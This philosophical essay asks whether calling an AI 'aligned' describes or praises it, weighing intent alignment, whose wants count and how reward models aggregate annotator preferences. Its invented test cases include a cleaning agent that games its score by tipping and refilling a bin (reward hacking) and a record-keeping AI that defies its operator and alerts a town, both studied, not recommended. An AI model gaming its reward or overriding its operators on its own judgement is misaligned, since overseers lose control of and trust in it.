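# Is "Aligned AI" a Description or an Evaluation?

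## The question and the cases used to test it

AI alignment is the field of research on getting AI systems to do what people intend, or to act according to people's values. The word "aligned" is now used well beyond the field. Companies describe their products as "aligned", and investigators describe systems that have gone wrong as "misaligned". A typical sentence is "This model is aligned."

Calling an AI model "aligned" can be a report or an expression of approval. As a report, it means that the model's conduct matches something, perhaps the wishes of the company that built it, and an observer could check the match by watching the model work. As approval, it means that the model has turned out as it should and that other people can relax about it. Speakers usually mean both. The philosophical question is whether approval is part of what "aligned" means, or whether the word only reports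 a match that people happen to welcome.

Companies use "aligned" in ways that can be read as either description or evaluation, sometimes in the same announcement. On 5 November 2026 OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* announced a model for finding security flaws in software under the headline "Advancing the frontier of aligned cybersecurity agents". The line beneath says the model looks for flaws "while staying within the scope that researchers set". Whether an agent stayed within its scope can be checked in its logs. But the word is probably also meant as praise, since it appears in the headline of a product launch, where a company puts things it expects readers to think well of.

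In a risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that this "appears to be the best-aligned model" it had released. That sounds like praise, though "best" may only indicate degree, as in "best-documented". A LessWrong post, *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*, quotes Anthropic's judgement that the same model probably poses the greatest alignment-related risk of any the company has released. Both statements can be true because the model is also more capable than its predecessors and people leave it to work alone more often, so even "best-aligned" does not mean "safe".

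Some critics think it is harmful that "alignment" can be understood in two ways. In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) argue that the word evokes moral harmony between machines and human values, while researchers use much narrower measures, such as how well a system has learned from people's stated preferences. A developer can then benefit from the goodwill the broad sense creates and fall back on the narrow one when someone objects. This claim is about what audiences take away from the word, and it could be true even if moral harmony were not part of the word's meaning, just as "natural" helps sell food without meaning "healthy".

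### A relation with two blanks

"This model is aligned" is also incomplete. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *Position*, begin by observing that alignment is a relation, in which *x* is aligned with *y* when the two agree in some way. Anyone who speaks of AI alignment therefore has to say what is supposed to match what. On this schema, "aligned" is like "north of" in needing a second term.

People fill the first blank with different things. Some use a model's behaviour on tasks that a laboratory can measure. Others use the goal that a future, far more powerful system would pursue, or a deployed product together with the social setting where people use it. Two speakers may agree on every fact about a chatbot and still disagree over whether it is aligned, because one is talking about its answers and the other about its effect on a school.

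The second blank varies even more. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls a system misaligned when it tends to behave in ways that conflict with somebody's intentions, and context determines whether that is the developer, the user, a particular community or society as a whole. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) also leaves open which agents a system should be aligned to, and whether it should match their preferences, the preferences they would have under better conditions, their wellbeing or an ethical ranking of outcomes. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, asks whether a system should do what the user intends or what is good for the user. The person or group whose wants, instructions or interests a system is supposed to serve is usually called its *principal*. A full alignment claim has to specify who the principal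 is and which of these things, such as the principal's preferences or wellbeing, the system matches.

The schema clarifies a good deal, but it does not answer the question about approval. "North of" is a purely geographical relation, and "north of Leeds" is a purely geographical description, but "north of the nicest town in Yorkshire" is not, because nobody can apply it without a view about which town is nicest. Similarly, "aligned with what the operator wants" may well be a description, while "aligned with what is right" contains a value judgement in its second blank, even if the relation itself is neutral. When a speaker leaves that blank empty, as in "This model is aligned", the hearer has to fill it and may fill it with "what is right".

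### Describing and evaluating

A term or claim is *descriptive*, like "square", if it conveys how things are without presenting them as good, bad, required or forbidden. It is *evaluative*, like "good", if it presents something as good or bad, either in general or in some respect. It is hard to draw the boundary in a way that all philosophers accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Thick Ethical Concepts* suggests that a neutral account may be little more than a long list of terms that people would generally place on the "is" side of the "is"/"ought" contrast, with everything else counting as evaluative. It adds that the line may be vague, and that "honest" might fall on it.

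Calling a claim evaluative under these definitions does not yet mean that it states no fact. Some philosophers have held that evaluations only express attitudes and so cannot be true or false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Thick Concepts* also describes a weaker distinction, on which the descriptive is whatever is not evaluative, and evaluations may or may not be factual. This report uses the weaker distinction, because the stronger one would settle by definition what moral sceptics and moral realists disagree about. The words "in some respect" allow for evaluations that are not moral. "This is a good knife" is evaluative, but it concerns how well the knife cuts and has nothing to do with morality. If "aligned" is evaluative, it might be so in this non-moral way.

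Evaluative concepts differ in how much they describe. A *thin* concept, such as wrong, has little descriptive content. Someone who hears only that Max did something wrong does not know whether he lied, stole or missed a funeral. A *thick* concept combines evaluation with substantial description. Someone who calls Jane courageous praises her and also says that she is willing to face risk. Whether "aligned" expresses a thick concept, as "courageous" does, needs separate discussion.

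The last term to define is *normative premise*, meaning a premise about what ought to be done, or what there is reason to do, that an argument needs to reach its conclusion. Suppose someone argues that an operator should keep a system running because it does what the operator wants. This argument needs a further premise, perhaps that people should keep systems that do what their operators want, and that premise is normative. The idea that purely descriptive premises cannot by themselves yield a conclusion about what ought to be goes back to David Hume. Some philosophers dispute it, but it gives a useful test. If "the system is aligned" were descriptive, every argument from it to "so deploy it" would need a separate normative premise.

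### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Someone who says that alignment is "value-laden" may have any of three claims in mind.

One claim, about meaning, is that "aligned" is an evaluative word, so anyone who sincerely calls a system aligned presents it as good in some way. Another, about application, is that whatever the word means, nobody can work out whether it applies to a given system without making value judgements. The third, about importance, is that only someone who values certain things has any reason to care whether a system is aligned.

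The claim about importance can be true on its own. People test water for arsenic because it can kill them, yet "arsenic" is a descriptive word, and a chemist can detect it without judging whether death is bad. The claim about application can be true where the claim about meaning is false. A statistician who counts the households below a poverty line reports a number without evaluating anyone, but an official first had to decide what a household ought to be able to afford. The reverse may also be possible. The philosopher Philippa Foot held that "rude" condemns, but that a plain description is enough to show that it applies. The description is that someone caused offence by indicating a lack of respect. Her critics reject the argument, but it is at least not obvious that applying a word of condemnation always requires a value judgement.

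Much of the writing on alignment supports one of these claims but can easily be read as supporting another. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, separates the normative problem of deciding what a system's target should be from the epistemic problem of finding out what people want. He argues that human values provide no unique target because they conflict and change, and that alignment is to that extent not well defined. This is a good reason to think that whoever builds a system has to make a value judgement. It is a weaker reason to think that whoever describes the system afterwards has to make one, since an observer can report that a system matches its builders' chosen target while thinking the choice a poor one. It is hardly any reason to think that the word "aligned" is evaluative, since a purely descriptive phrase like "close to the capital" is also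 undefined until someone says which country.

Jha and colleagues make a related complaint, that talk of alignment hides normative disagreements behind definitions that look technical. They are probably right. But two people can disagree about which target deserves the name "alignment" even if they use a descriptive word for each target, much as they can disagree about which of two well-described houses to buy.

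The choice among the three claims matters especially to someone who doubts that there are moral facts. Moral error theory is the view that people who make moral claims are trying to state facts of a kind that do not exist. If this view is right and "aligned" is a moral evaluation by its meaning, then no system is truly aligned or misaligned, and engineers who test for alignment are testing for a property that does not exist. If only the claim about importance is true, the tests are unaffected, and the doubt applies to people's reasons for caring about the results.

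### The four cases

The question rarely arises in everyday use, because what the operator wants and what is good are mostly the same. For example, someone asks for a summary of a long document, gets an accurate one, and is better off. Cases where the two differ test whether "aligned" is a description or an evaluation. The four cases below are invented and simplified, but each resembles cases in the literature.

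**The tyrant case.** A dictator wants a capable AI system to find his opponents, ruin them and keep him in power for life. The system does not share his hatreds, but it correctly works out what he wants and tries to do all of it, with no hidden aims of its own. It fits a well-known definition from Paul Christiano, adopted by Carlsmith (2022) in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, under which a system is aligned with a person H if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) accepts the consequence for artificial general intelligence, which it assumes is powerful enough to dominate humanity. A fully aligned system of that kind pursues human goals by definition, so it will work towards bad outcomes if the humans in question have malicious goals. *Truthful AI* (2021) describes a milder case, in which a system is aligned with a principal who wants to deceive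 other people.

Some researchers are willing to call such systems aligned. The impact statement of a technical paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025), contains both readings of the word within a few lines. It presents "correctly aligned" agents as the aim of the work, and then warns that a malicious user could apply the same methods to "aligning agents in a harmful way". The second phrase does not show that the word is descriptive, because "kind in a harmful way" also makes sense, and "kind" is a standard example of an evaluative word. The tyrant case can test whether a speaker may call the system aligned and then withhold every kind of approval, including approval of it as a well-made tool.

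In the **disobedience case**, the manager of a chemical plant tells the AI system that keeps its records to falsify the entry for a leak into a river. The system refuses and sends the true figures to the town downstream, where people stop drinking the water in time. The system has defied its operator and done good. Many people would hesitate to call it misaligned, and the field's use of the word "alignment" partly supports them. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) observes that "alignment training" will often lead an AI agent to refuse when a malicious principal tries to use it for harm.

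The two-blank schema can handle this case, because a system trained to refuse such orders is misaligned with the manager but aligned with the developer, who wants the refusals. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, now contains both demands. Its five core values include being faithful to human intent and minimising harm, and the five often conflict, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. The case is therefore a better test if the developer also wanted plain obedience and is as annoyed as the manager. Anyone who still calls the system aligned must then either have filled the second blank with something other than what the people in charge of it want, such as the town's interests or what morality requires, or simply be praising it.

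**The recommender case.** The designers of a video site ask for a system that gets users to click as often as possible, and they get one. Users lose sleep, quarrel more and come to believe false things. Jha and colleagues note that critics sometimes call recommender systems misaligned with social values such as cohesion or truthfulness even when the systems work as their designers wanted. Suppose the designers wanted the clicks themselves, because advertisers pay for them, and never took clicks as a sign that users were content.

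Unlike the tyrant, these designers wish nobody ill, and the harm is a side effect. The case raises the question of whether bad results are enough to make a system misaligned. Großmann argues that they are not, because an aligned system can do harm by accident and a misaligned one may happen to do none. He imagines an AI system that invented the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, in the year 2000, to the satisfaction of everyone concerned. If Transformers did great damage decades later, judging by results would mean calling the original system misaligned because of events that nobody could have foreseen. He would instead judge the system against a target fixed beforehand. His example is persuasive about distant and unforeseeable harm, but it has less force against the critic of the recommender, who can say that the harm was foreseeable and that the designers chose the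 wrong target.

**The scoring case.** Engineers train an agent to clean a simulated room. Training awards a point for every piece of rubbish the agent drops into a bin, and strengthens whatever behaviour earned the points. The agent learns to tip the bin over and refill it repeatedly, so it scores highly while the room stays filthy. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. It arises because the score is only a proxy for what the engineers want, and hard optimisation can raise the score without achieving what they want. Großmann cites a formal result by Skalse and colleagues (2022) that pursuing a proxy can lower the true reward unless strong conditions hold. He also cites experiments by Gao and colleagues (2023) in which stronger optimisation first improved performance on the standard that mattered and then made it worse.

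The cleaning agent's behavior matches the score but not what the engineers wanted. In the recommender case, the designers got exactly what they wanted. Nearly everyone would call the cleaning agent misaligned, though it has hurt nobody. If "misaligned" is a complaint here, it is hard to read as a moral one. LaCroix and colleagues remark that when an earlier generation of programs failed to do what their developers intended, people blamed a defect in the logic or specification and called it a bug.

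## Alignment as trying to do what an operator wants

To report that a system is aligned without praising it, an observer needs a definition of "aligned" that doesn't imply praise. Paul Christiano published the best-known candidate in April 2018, while on OpenAI's safety team: an AI system A is aligned with an operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". The dictator's system fits this definition. Christiano compares an aligned system to a human assistant who is trying as hard as possible to do what an employer wants, a comparison that holds even if the employer is a swindler.

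Christiano meant the definition to be narrow. He described alignment as the problem of getting an AI system to try to do the right thing, and treated working out which thing is right as a separate problem. "The right thing" is a surprising phrase, since the definition mentions only what H wants, and he was probably speaking loosely. But *AI alignment*, a later summary on his website, describes the problem as building machines that faithfully try to do what people want, and adds in brackets "or what we ought to want them to do". Anyone applying this longer version would have to judge what people ought to want, so only the 2018 wording is a serious candidate for a descriptive definition.

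### Trying, wanting and the apples

"Trying" refers to A's motives. A system may misunderstand an instruction, overlook a side effect or fail to realise that H would mind it, and still be aligned. It may even build an unaligned system by accident while trying to build an aligned one. In Christiano's view, more knowledge would make it a better assistant without making it more aligned. A chess program that keeps losing to mediocre players may therefore be perfectly aligned with a programmer who wants it to win. A system that behaves well only because its makers have locked it in a secure box is not aligned, even if they are satisfied with it.

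Many machine learning researchers use "aligned" differently. Jha and colleagues describe a conception they call Task Reliability, under which a system is misaligned to the extent that its outputs fall short of the most competent ones possible. By that standard, the losing chess program is misaligned, and making a system more skilled always makes it more aligned.

Christiano later told Filan, who hosts a podcast on AI safety research, that his more specific term for the property is "intent alignment", and that a system is misaligned "if it's not trying to do what we want it to do". Taken literally, this makes a toaster misaligned, because a toaster is not trying to do anything. He had been more careful in 2018, when he said that it may make no sense to ask whether a very low-ability system is aligned, such as one that cannot recognise or communicate with H. A misaligned system is better understood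 as one that is trying to do something other than what H wants.

Christiano illustrates the rest of the definition with fruit. Suppose that A thinks H likes apples and goes to the shop to buy some, when H really prefers oranges. Whether A is trying to do what H wants depends on how one reads the sentence, and philosophers have Latin names for the two readings:

- *De re* ("about the thing"): there is some action that H wants A to do, and A is trying to do that action.
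- *De dicto* ("about what is said"): A is trying to make it true that it does what H wants, whatever that turns out to be.

H wants oranges and A is trying to buy apples, so the *de re* reading is false. The *de dicto* reading is true, because A is buying apples only to do what H wants. Christiano intends the *de dicto* reading and calls the apple-buyer aligned. On the same reading, A should also be trying to do what H wants when it decides whether to ask which fruit to buy, so it should consider how much H cares and how annoying the question would be.

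A machine can also satisfy the *de re* reading without satisfying the *de dicto* one. A machine that buys oranges every Tuesday, regardless of anybody's tastes, is trying to do what H wants in the *de re* sense as long as H likes oranges, but it would keep buying them if H developed an allergy. The *de dicto* reading excludes this machine, which seems right, since it is only by luck that the machine buys what H wants.

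Christiano himself calls the definition "extremely imprecise", partly because nobody is sure how to apply words like "intention" and "motive" to an AI system. A system's motive can't be inferred from its training objective. Evolution optimised human beings for reproductive fitness, yet people do not try to maximise it. He thinks "what H wants" is even more problematic than "trying", and says that by "want" he means a hard-to-define idealisation of what people want, rather than anything narrow.

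A word can be imprecise without being evaluative, as "bald" is. The idealisation is more worrying, because one way to idealise people's wants is to ask what they should want. A person's "intention" is also ambiguous, as Großmann points out, since it may be an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence or an outcome the person would have endorsed. If people choose among these meanings once something has gone wrong, they can call almost any harm "unintended". Calling an AI misaligned on that basis would express little more than the speaker's dislike of the result.

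### Intentions, outcomes and values

Under Christiano's definition, A can be aligned with H whatever its reason for trying to do what H wants. A system that cares only about making paperclips might do H's accounts for a wage and spend the wage on paperclips. It would be trying to do what H wants, just as a plumber with no personal interest in H's kitchen would. Another system might do the accounts because it shares H's values and wants H's business to thrive. Both are aligned with H by this definition, but H has reason to care about the difference. The first system will stop when the wage stops, and it may take H's money without doing the accounts if it ever can.

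Sharing H's values does not guarantee intent alignment either. An online discussion of Christiano's definition, *What term do people use for the definition of alignment*, gives the example of an employer who wants her parents to be well looked after but probably does not intend her employee to look after them. If he shared her goals so completely that he left his desk and drove to her parents' house, he would be serving one of her goals but not doing what she wants him to do.

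Contributors to that discussion distinguish four relations that people confuse. An AI system may intend to do what a human wants it to do, or actually do it. It may also intend to pursue the human's true goals, or actually achieve them. Christiano defines intent alignment as the intention to do what the human wants. The contributors disagree about what "outcome alignment" means. One uses it for a system whose effects match "what's good", and another for a system that achieves what the human wants it to do.

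Outcome alignment is evaluative on the first usage and, in most cases, descriptive on the second. If H wanted a bridge inspected by Friday, and the system inspected it by Thursday, an observer can report the success without judging anything good. The distinction between descriptive and evaluative claims therefore does not match the distinction between claims about a system's intentions and claims about its results. *Value alignment*, the agreement of a system's goals or conduct with some set of values, is likewise descriptive if the values are those that certain people hold, and evaluative if they are the correct ones.

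A rival definition is openly evaluative. In *AI alignment*, Yudkowsky defines the subject as research into how to develop advanced AI so that running it "produces good outcomes in the real world". He treats "good" as a placeholder for complicated ideas that are still under debate. The definition is still evaluative, because whoever fills in the placeholder will have to say what is good. Yet he also says that the word "alignment" should suggest pointing an AI in a direction, as engineers have to point a rocket. That image is neutral about whether the direction is good, since armies also point rockets at cities.

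Gabriel's list of things that a system might be aligned with is finer than any of these contrasts. He distinguishes six.

| Target | What the system does | Can one state it without evaluative words? |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What the person tells it to do | Yes |
| Expressed intentions | What the person means it to do | Yes |
| Revealed preferences | What the person's behaviour shows they prefer | Yes |
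| Ideal preferences | What the person would want if rational and informed | Only if "rational" is not evaluative |
| Interests | What is best for the person | No |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, as the person or society defines it | Yes, if it reports moral beliefs |

It can be bad to follow a person's instructions, intentions or preferences. King Midas asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and got his wish. But an observer can report what Midas said, meant or usually chose without approving of any of it.

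Christiano's definition looks close to Gabriel's "expressed intentions" if "wants" has its everyday sense, and closer to his "ideal preferences" if the wants are idealised. Ideal preferences are what a rational and well-informed person would want, so their content depends on what "rational" means. If being rational only means choosing effective means to one's ends, such a person can want anything, including other people's ruin. Some philosophers hold that rationality also rules out worthless ends, such as devoting one's life to counting blades of grass. If they are right, nobody can say what a rational person would want without first judging which ends are worth having.

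Interests are evaluative, even though researchers can measure many of the things that contribute to them. A survey can show that people in a town are healthy, educated and well fed, but the claim that these things make their lives go well is a value judgement. The entry for values is, surprisingly, descriptive. Because it includes the words "as the person or society defines it", it concerns what somebody thinks is right rather than what is right, and an anthropologist could report that about a society whose morals she detests. Gabriel accepts that in practice developers would have to align AI with beliefs about value rather than with value itself. But he also says that a maximally aligned system would do what it ought to do, "judged from an appropriate evaluative standpoint", and deciding which standpoint is appropriate requires an evaluation.

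### The argument for the descriptive reading

Given these distinctions, the case for treating Christiano's definition as descriptive is short. The section titles in brackets show where to find the main test of each premise.

1. What H wants is a psychological fact about H. ("Choosing whose wants count"; "Deciding what a person wants when the instruction is unclear")
2. What A is trying to do is a psychological fact about A or, if machines have no psychology, a functional fact about how A selects its actions. ("Whether attributing wants and intentions presupposes standards of rationality")
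3. A relation between two such facts is itself a fact of the same kind. ("Whether a misaligned AI system is malfunctioning"; "Theories of health as a model for defining alignment")
4. "A is aligned with H" means that A is trying to do what H wants, and nothing more. ("How evaluations and incident reports use the word"; "Whether 'aligned' is a thick concept like 'cruel' or 'courageous'"; "Whether the description in 'aligned' can be separated from the evaluation"; "Persuasive definitions of alignment")
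5. So "aligned with H" is descriptive.

Premise 1 fits how people ordinarily talk. A shop assistant who says a customer wants cigarettes has not recommended smoking. But the premise takes H as given and doesn't settle whose wants a system should serve. Premise 2 is less secure. People work out what others are trying to do partly by assuming that they reason fairly well, and that assumption may bring in a standard of good reasoning. If so, premise 1 has the same weakness.

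Premise 3 looks like a point of logic, but it might seem to have counterexamples, because some people's wants can only be described in evaluative words. Suppose H wants A to divide her estate fairly among her children. It might seem that nobody could say whether A is aligned with H without deciding what is fair.

An observer can report that A is trying to divide the estate fairly while having no opinion about which division is fair, just as someone who doesn't believe in Zeus can report that the ancient Greeks tried to please him. To report that A has *succeeded*, the observer has to call the division fair, which is an evaluation. So even the modest kind of outcome alignment, achieving what H wants, becomes evaluative whenever H wants something good, fair or kind. Intent alignment remains descriptive in these cases if it is read *de dicto*. On the *de re* reading, A must be trying to make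 the particular division that H wants, and the observer would need to know which division that is. Christiano chose the *de dicto* reading for other reasons, but treating "aligned" as a description depends on it here.

A more serious doubt about premise 3 is that people seldom just note a mismatch between a system's aims and what its operator wants. They call it a failure, which seems to imply that the system ought to have met some standard. A defender of the argument can reply that, if so, calling the mismatch a failure adds a judgment to the description.

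The argument depends most on premise 4, the only premise about a word. The other premises concern facts, and a word can describe an ordinary fact and still express condemnation, as Foot held that "rude" does. The conclusion about what "aligned" means therefore requires the phrase "and nothing more", and Christiano's definition cannot provide evidence for that phrase.

The argument also doesn't cover everything people want to know in practice. In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, LaCroix (2026) argues that what matters is whether a system is aligned enough, for whom and at what cost. Christiano's definition specifies for whom, namely H, but sets no threshold for "enough". An engineer might describe how consistently a system tries to do what its operator wants, much as she might describe a rope's strength. But if she says the system is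 aligned enough to run a power station, she is relying on a view about how much risk the neighbours should bear.

### Verdicts on the four cases

The dictator's system is aligned with him because it tries to do what he wants. It would be just as aligned if it despised him and did so only to get electricity.

The record-keeper at the chemical plant is misaligned with the manager, and with the developer too if the developer also wanted plain obedience. In the interview with Filan, Christiano accepts the comparison between a misaligned system and a bad employee. The manager would consider the record-keeper a bad employee, but people who drink from the river would probably disagree.

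Changing H is one way to avoid both verdicts. In the same interview Christiano speaks of what "we" want, and of a misaligned system "working at cross purposes to humanity". If H is humanity, the dictator's system is presumably misaligned, and the record-keeper may be aligned. But humanity does not operate either system. It is also doubtful that humanity wants things as straightforwardly as a manager does, and if it doesn't, premise 1 loses most of its appeal.

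The recommender and the cleaning agent are harder for the definition than they look, because neither represents itself as having designers. The recommender pursues clicks and would continue to if its designers changed their minds, like the machine that buys oranges on Tuesdays, so it is not trying to do what they want in the *de dicto* sense. Only the *de re* reading gives the verdicts most people would expect. On that reading, the recommender is aligned with its designers because they want clicks, while the cleaning agent is misaligned with its engineers because it pursues points and they want a clean room.

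Christiano allows that the *de re* reading would be defensible, and his remark about systems of very low ability suggests that he might not apply the definition to these two systems. That would be a problem, because the cleaning agent is a very clear case of misalignment. The sensible fix is to use the *de re* reading for systems too simple to have any notion of an operator. The verdicts on these two cases would still be descriptive, because people can identify clicks and clean rooms without evaluating them.

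Critics who call the recommender misaligned are using a different conception, which Jha and colleagues call Social Judiciousness. Under this conception, a system is misaligned if its outputs create or worsen "undesirable societal trends". "Undesirable" is an evaluative word, so these critics are not contradicting a designer who uses Christiano's conception.

It is useful to know that the dictator's system passes and the honest record-keeper fails, though these verdicts may seem absurd. A foreign government that fears the dictator needs to know whether his system will do as he wishes, because a system secretly pursuing its own aims poses a different danger and needs a different remedy. An inspector at the chemical plant needs to know whether a manager can get the record-keeper to lie. People who disagree about politics and morality could investigate either question together, which would be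 hard if they first had to agree on whether the system's aims were good.

The opposing complaint is that this definition leaves out most of the people AI might affect, and many who worry about AI are worried for all of them. By Yudkowsky's definition, a machine that keeps a dictator in power for life would hardly count as aligned. On this view, a company that promised the public aligned AI and delivered a machine that obeys its owner would have broken its promise.

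Christiano has said that his problem needs a name, but that he has no strong view on whether the name should be "alignment". This is reasonable, but it makes his definition a proposal about how to use the word, and therefore poor evidence of what other people already mean by it.

The complaint has little force against the phrase Christiano defined, "aligned with" someone. An intelligence analyst could write "The system is aligned with the dictator" without seeming to take the dictator's side. Premise 4 is plausible for that phrase. But saying of the same system only that it "is aligned" sounds wrong until the speaker explains with whom, and companies use this shorter form in their headlines.

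## Choosing whose wants count

The short form, "The model is aligned", leaves out the principal. A quick argument runs from that omission to the conclusion that alignment claims are never purely descriptive:

1. "The model is aligned" is neither true nor false until somebody settles whose wants it concerns.
2. Only a judgement about whose wants ought to count can settle that.
3. So every complete alignment claim contains a value judgement.

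LaCroix seems to have something like this in mind. He complains that the usual definition of alignment doesn't specify whose values are the target, and infers that alignment is a "relational and evaluative judgment". He is right that it is relational, but he needs step 2 to conclude that it is evaluative, and step 2 is doubtful.

Choosing what to measure from can be a value judgement even though the measurement is not. In 1884, for example, delegates from some two dozen countries met in Washington and chose Greenwich as the line from which to measure longitude, partly because most ships already used British charts. The French abstained, and French maps went on using Paris for decades. Commerce and national pride influenced the choice, but a navigator who reports that her ship is 20 degrees west of Greenwich isn't praising Greenwich. Doctors make a similar choice when they decide which population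 to compare a patient with.

The same goes for a named principal, which is why an analyst can call a system aligned with the dictator without taking his side.

LaCroix would object that the measurement isn't neutral either. He calls benchmarks, the standard tests that researchers run on models, "normative artefacts" because their designers decide which errors matter, to whom, and how many are acceptable. Setting a pass mark is a value judgement, as is deciding that a system is aligned enough to run a power station. But "the record-keeper obeyed 990 of these 1,000 orders" is a description, and someone who would have chosen different orders or a different pass mark can still accept it.

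He also argues that nobody can measure misalignment for complex goals, because anyone who could measure the gap between a system's formal objective and the true one could use that measurement to write a better objective. That may be true, but it concerns what people can find out. The number of ants alive at noon today is a descriptive matter even though nobody can count them.

### Leaving the principal out

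This reply only defends claims that name a principal, and many don't. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (Dönmez and Falenska, 2026) reviewed 281 papers on making the behaviour of language technology socially desirable. Annotators labelled the behaviour each paper was aiming for, and the most common label was "underspecified", used when the abstract didn't clearly state one. Some of these papers may have been clearer in the main text, but when the reviewers read a selection more closely, they found that papers often didn't make clear which population the system was supposed to suit.

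A speaker who omits the principal does not necessarily mean the one who *ought* to count. People often fill such gaps without evaluating anything. Sailors take "20 degrees west" to mean west of Greenwich. Passers-by take an "Open" sign to mean open to the public, so a shopkeeper who hangs one and then admits only members has misled them, even though "open" is hardly a word of praise. So perhaps hearers infer from context that the missing principal is whoever operates the system.

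The tyrant case counts against this. Everybody knows who operates that system, yet calling it "aligned" without saying with whom still sounds wrong. Hearers may be looking for a principal who deserves to be served, as the incompleteness argument implies, and rejecting the tyrant. Or their default may be humanity, because researchers have often described their aim as aligning AI with human values. In that case the default is a convention, like measuring longitude from Greenwich, and a speaker can use it without judging that humanity deserves to be served.

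One way to tell these explanations apart is to look at how disagreements end. The manager of the chemical plant calls the record-keeper misaligned, and a woman who drinks from the river calls it aligned. Once each has said whom they had in mind, they can agree that the record-keeper is misaligned with the manager and aligned with the town. If that ends the dispute, they had simply left out the principal. If they go on arguing about who may use the word without qualification, they are arguing about whose wants should matter. Both probably happen, so some unqualified uses of "aligned" contain a value judgement. This is a weaker conclusion than that of the incompleteness argument, which was that all alignment claims contain one.

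If the default is humanity, though, the earlier doubt still applies, because humanity may not want things the way one person does. The same is true of much smaller groups.

### When the principal is a group

Ana, Ben and Chloe are partners in a bakery. They ask an AI system to spend the year's surplus on whatever the partnership wants. It could buy a new oven, add the money to their savings or pay the staff a bonus, and the partners rank these options as follows.

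| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Oven | Savings | Bonus |
| Ben | Savings | Bonus | Oven |
| Chloe | Bonus | Oven | Savings |

Ana and Chloe prefer the oven to savings, Ana and Ben prefer savings to the bonus, and Ben and Chloe prefer the bonus to the oven. The majority's preferences are therefore circular, although each partner's own ranking is coherent. The system could know everything each partner wants and still find no option that a majority prefers to both of the others.

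The partners could get an answer by adopting a procedure, but the answer would depend on which one they chose. Suppose they vote on two options and then put the winner against the third. If they start with the oven and savings, the oven wins and then loses to the bonus. Starting with savings and the bonus leads to the oven, and starting with the bonus and the oven leads to savings. The option left out of the first vote always wins, so whoever chooses the order decides the result. Awarding two points for a first choice and one for a second produces a tie, with three points for each option. If the system buys the oven, nobody can say whether it has done what the partnership wants until the partnership has a rule.

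Developers of language models run into the same problem, often without noticing. In a common training method, annotators compare pairs of answers, and a "reward model" learns to give each answer a score that predicts their choices. Developers then train the language model to produce answers with high scores. Halpern, Micha and colleagues point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) that when annotators disagree, this method also combines their preferences, using a rule that nobody may have chosen.

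The standard reward model assumes that the chance of an annotator preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores. If data is unlimited and the model can score each answer separately, the best-fitting scores make each answer's predicted average win rate across comparisons match its actual one. Answers with higher win rates get higher scores, so the model ranks answers by how often annotators prefer them to a randomly drawn alternative. This is the Borda count, an eighteenth-century voting rule. But many developers first replace each split vote with the majority's choice, treating the minority as noise. Halpern and colleagues note that this produces the Copeland rule instead, which ranks answers by how many others they beat in head-to-head majority votes.

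The two rules can disagree even where there is no cycle. Suppose three of five annotators rank three answers A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C by three votes to two, so Copeland puts A first. But annotators prefer A to a random alternative 60 per cent of the time. They prefer B to A 40 per cent of the time and to C every time, an average of 70 per cent, so Borda puts B first. A step that an engineer might regard as tidying the data has changed what "the annotators want", even though no annotator's opinion has changed.

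Borda is also sensitive to near-duplicates. Halpern and colleagues consider this a particular problem for language models because the models produce many paraphrases of the same answer. In the example, adding three rewordings of A that the annotators like exactly as much as the original puts A ahead, by 54 per cent to 52.

Borda and Copeland start from the same rankings, so more information about the rankings won't settle which rule to use. People usually argue for a rule on its merits. Borda tends to pick answers that few people strongly object to, and its critics complain that it rewards blandness. Someone has a reason to prefer Borda if they think an answer everyone can live with is better than one that a bare majority loves, which is a normative premise. The right rule may also depend on its purpose. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that counting everyone's preferences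 equally seems appropriate if the aim is to increase people's immediate welfare, but less so if the preferences are people's considered judgements and already take law and morality into account.

A group may also already have a rule for settling disagreements. If the bakery's partnership agreement says that Ana decides when the partners are deadlocked, then for legal purposes the partnership wants an oven. An accountant can report this even if she thinks the agreement is unfair to Ben. The descriptive reading therefore still works for groups with a settled procedure, such as firms and parliaments.

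Humanity has no such procedure. On a few matters this makes no difference. Almost everyone wants not to be killed by a machine, for example, so any plausible rule would give that result. But on abortion, free speech, or how much risk to accept for economic growth, anyone who claims to know what humanity wants has picked a rule, probably because they judged it better than the alternatives.

### Fair principles instead of true ones

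Gabriel, who drew up the list of six alignment targets, suggests that people who disagree like this look for principles they could all accept as fair, despite their different moral beliefs. He doesn't think the task is to find the true moral theory and build it into machines, because even someone who found it couldn't persuade everybody else and would have to impose it on them. The principles might be ones that many traditions already support, such as human rights, or ones that people would choose if they didn't know their own beliefs or place in society. People might also discuss the options and vote.

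Gabriel later argued, in *A Matter of Principle?* (2025), that aligning AI with intentions, or with being "helpful, honest and harmless", gives too little guidance when a system has to deal with several parties. He argued that AI should instead be aligned with whatever principles fair processes produce. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) makes a similar argument about assistants, since users, developers and wider society may want different things from them, and adds that people should actively endorse the principles.

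Großmann agrees that this is more plausible than assuming a single correct set of values, but rightly objects that it only moves the problem, because somebody now has to define a fair process. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, want AI systems to approximate the agreements that the affected parties would reach under ideal conditions. In their main formalisation, the best arrangement has the highest *product* of everyone's gains over having no agreement. If one arrangement gives two people gains of 9 and 1, and another gives them 4 each, the products are 9 and 16, so the second is better, although its total is lower. They acknowledge that other theorists would maximise the total, or look for an arrangement that nobody could reasonably reject.

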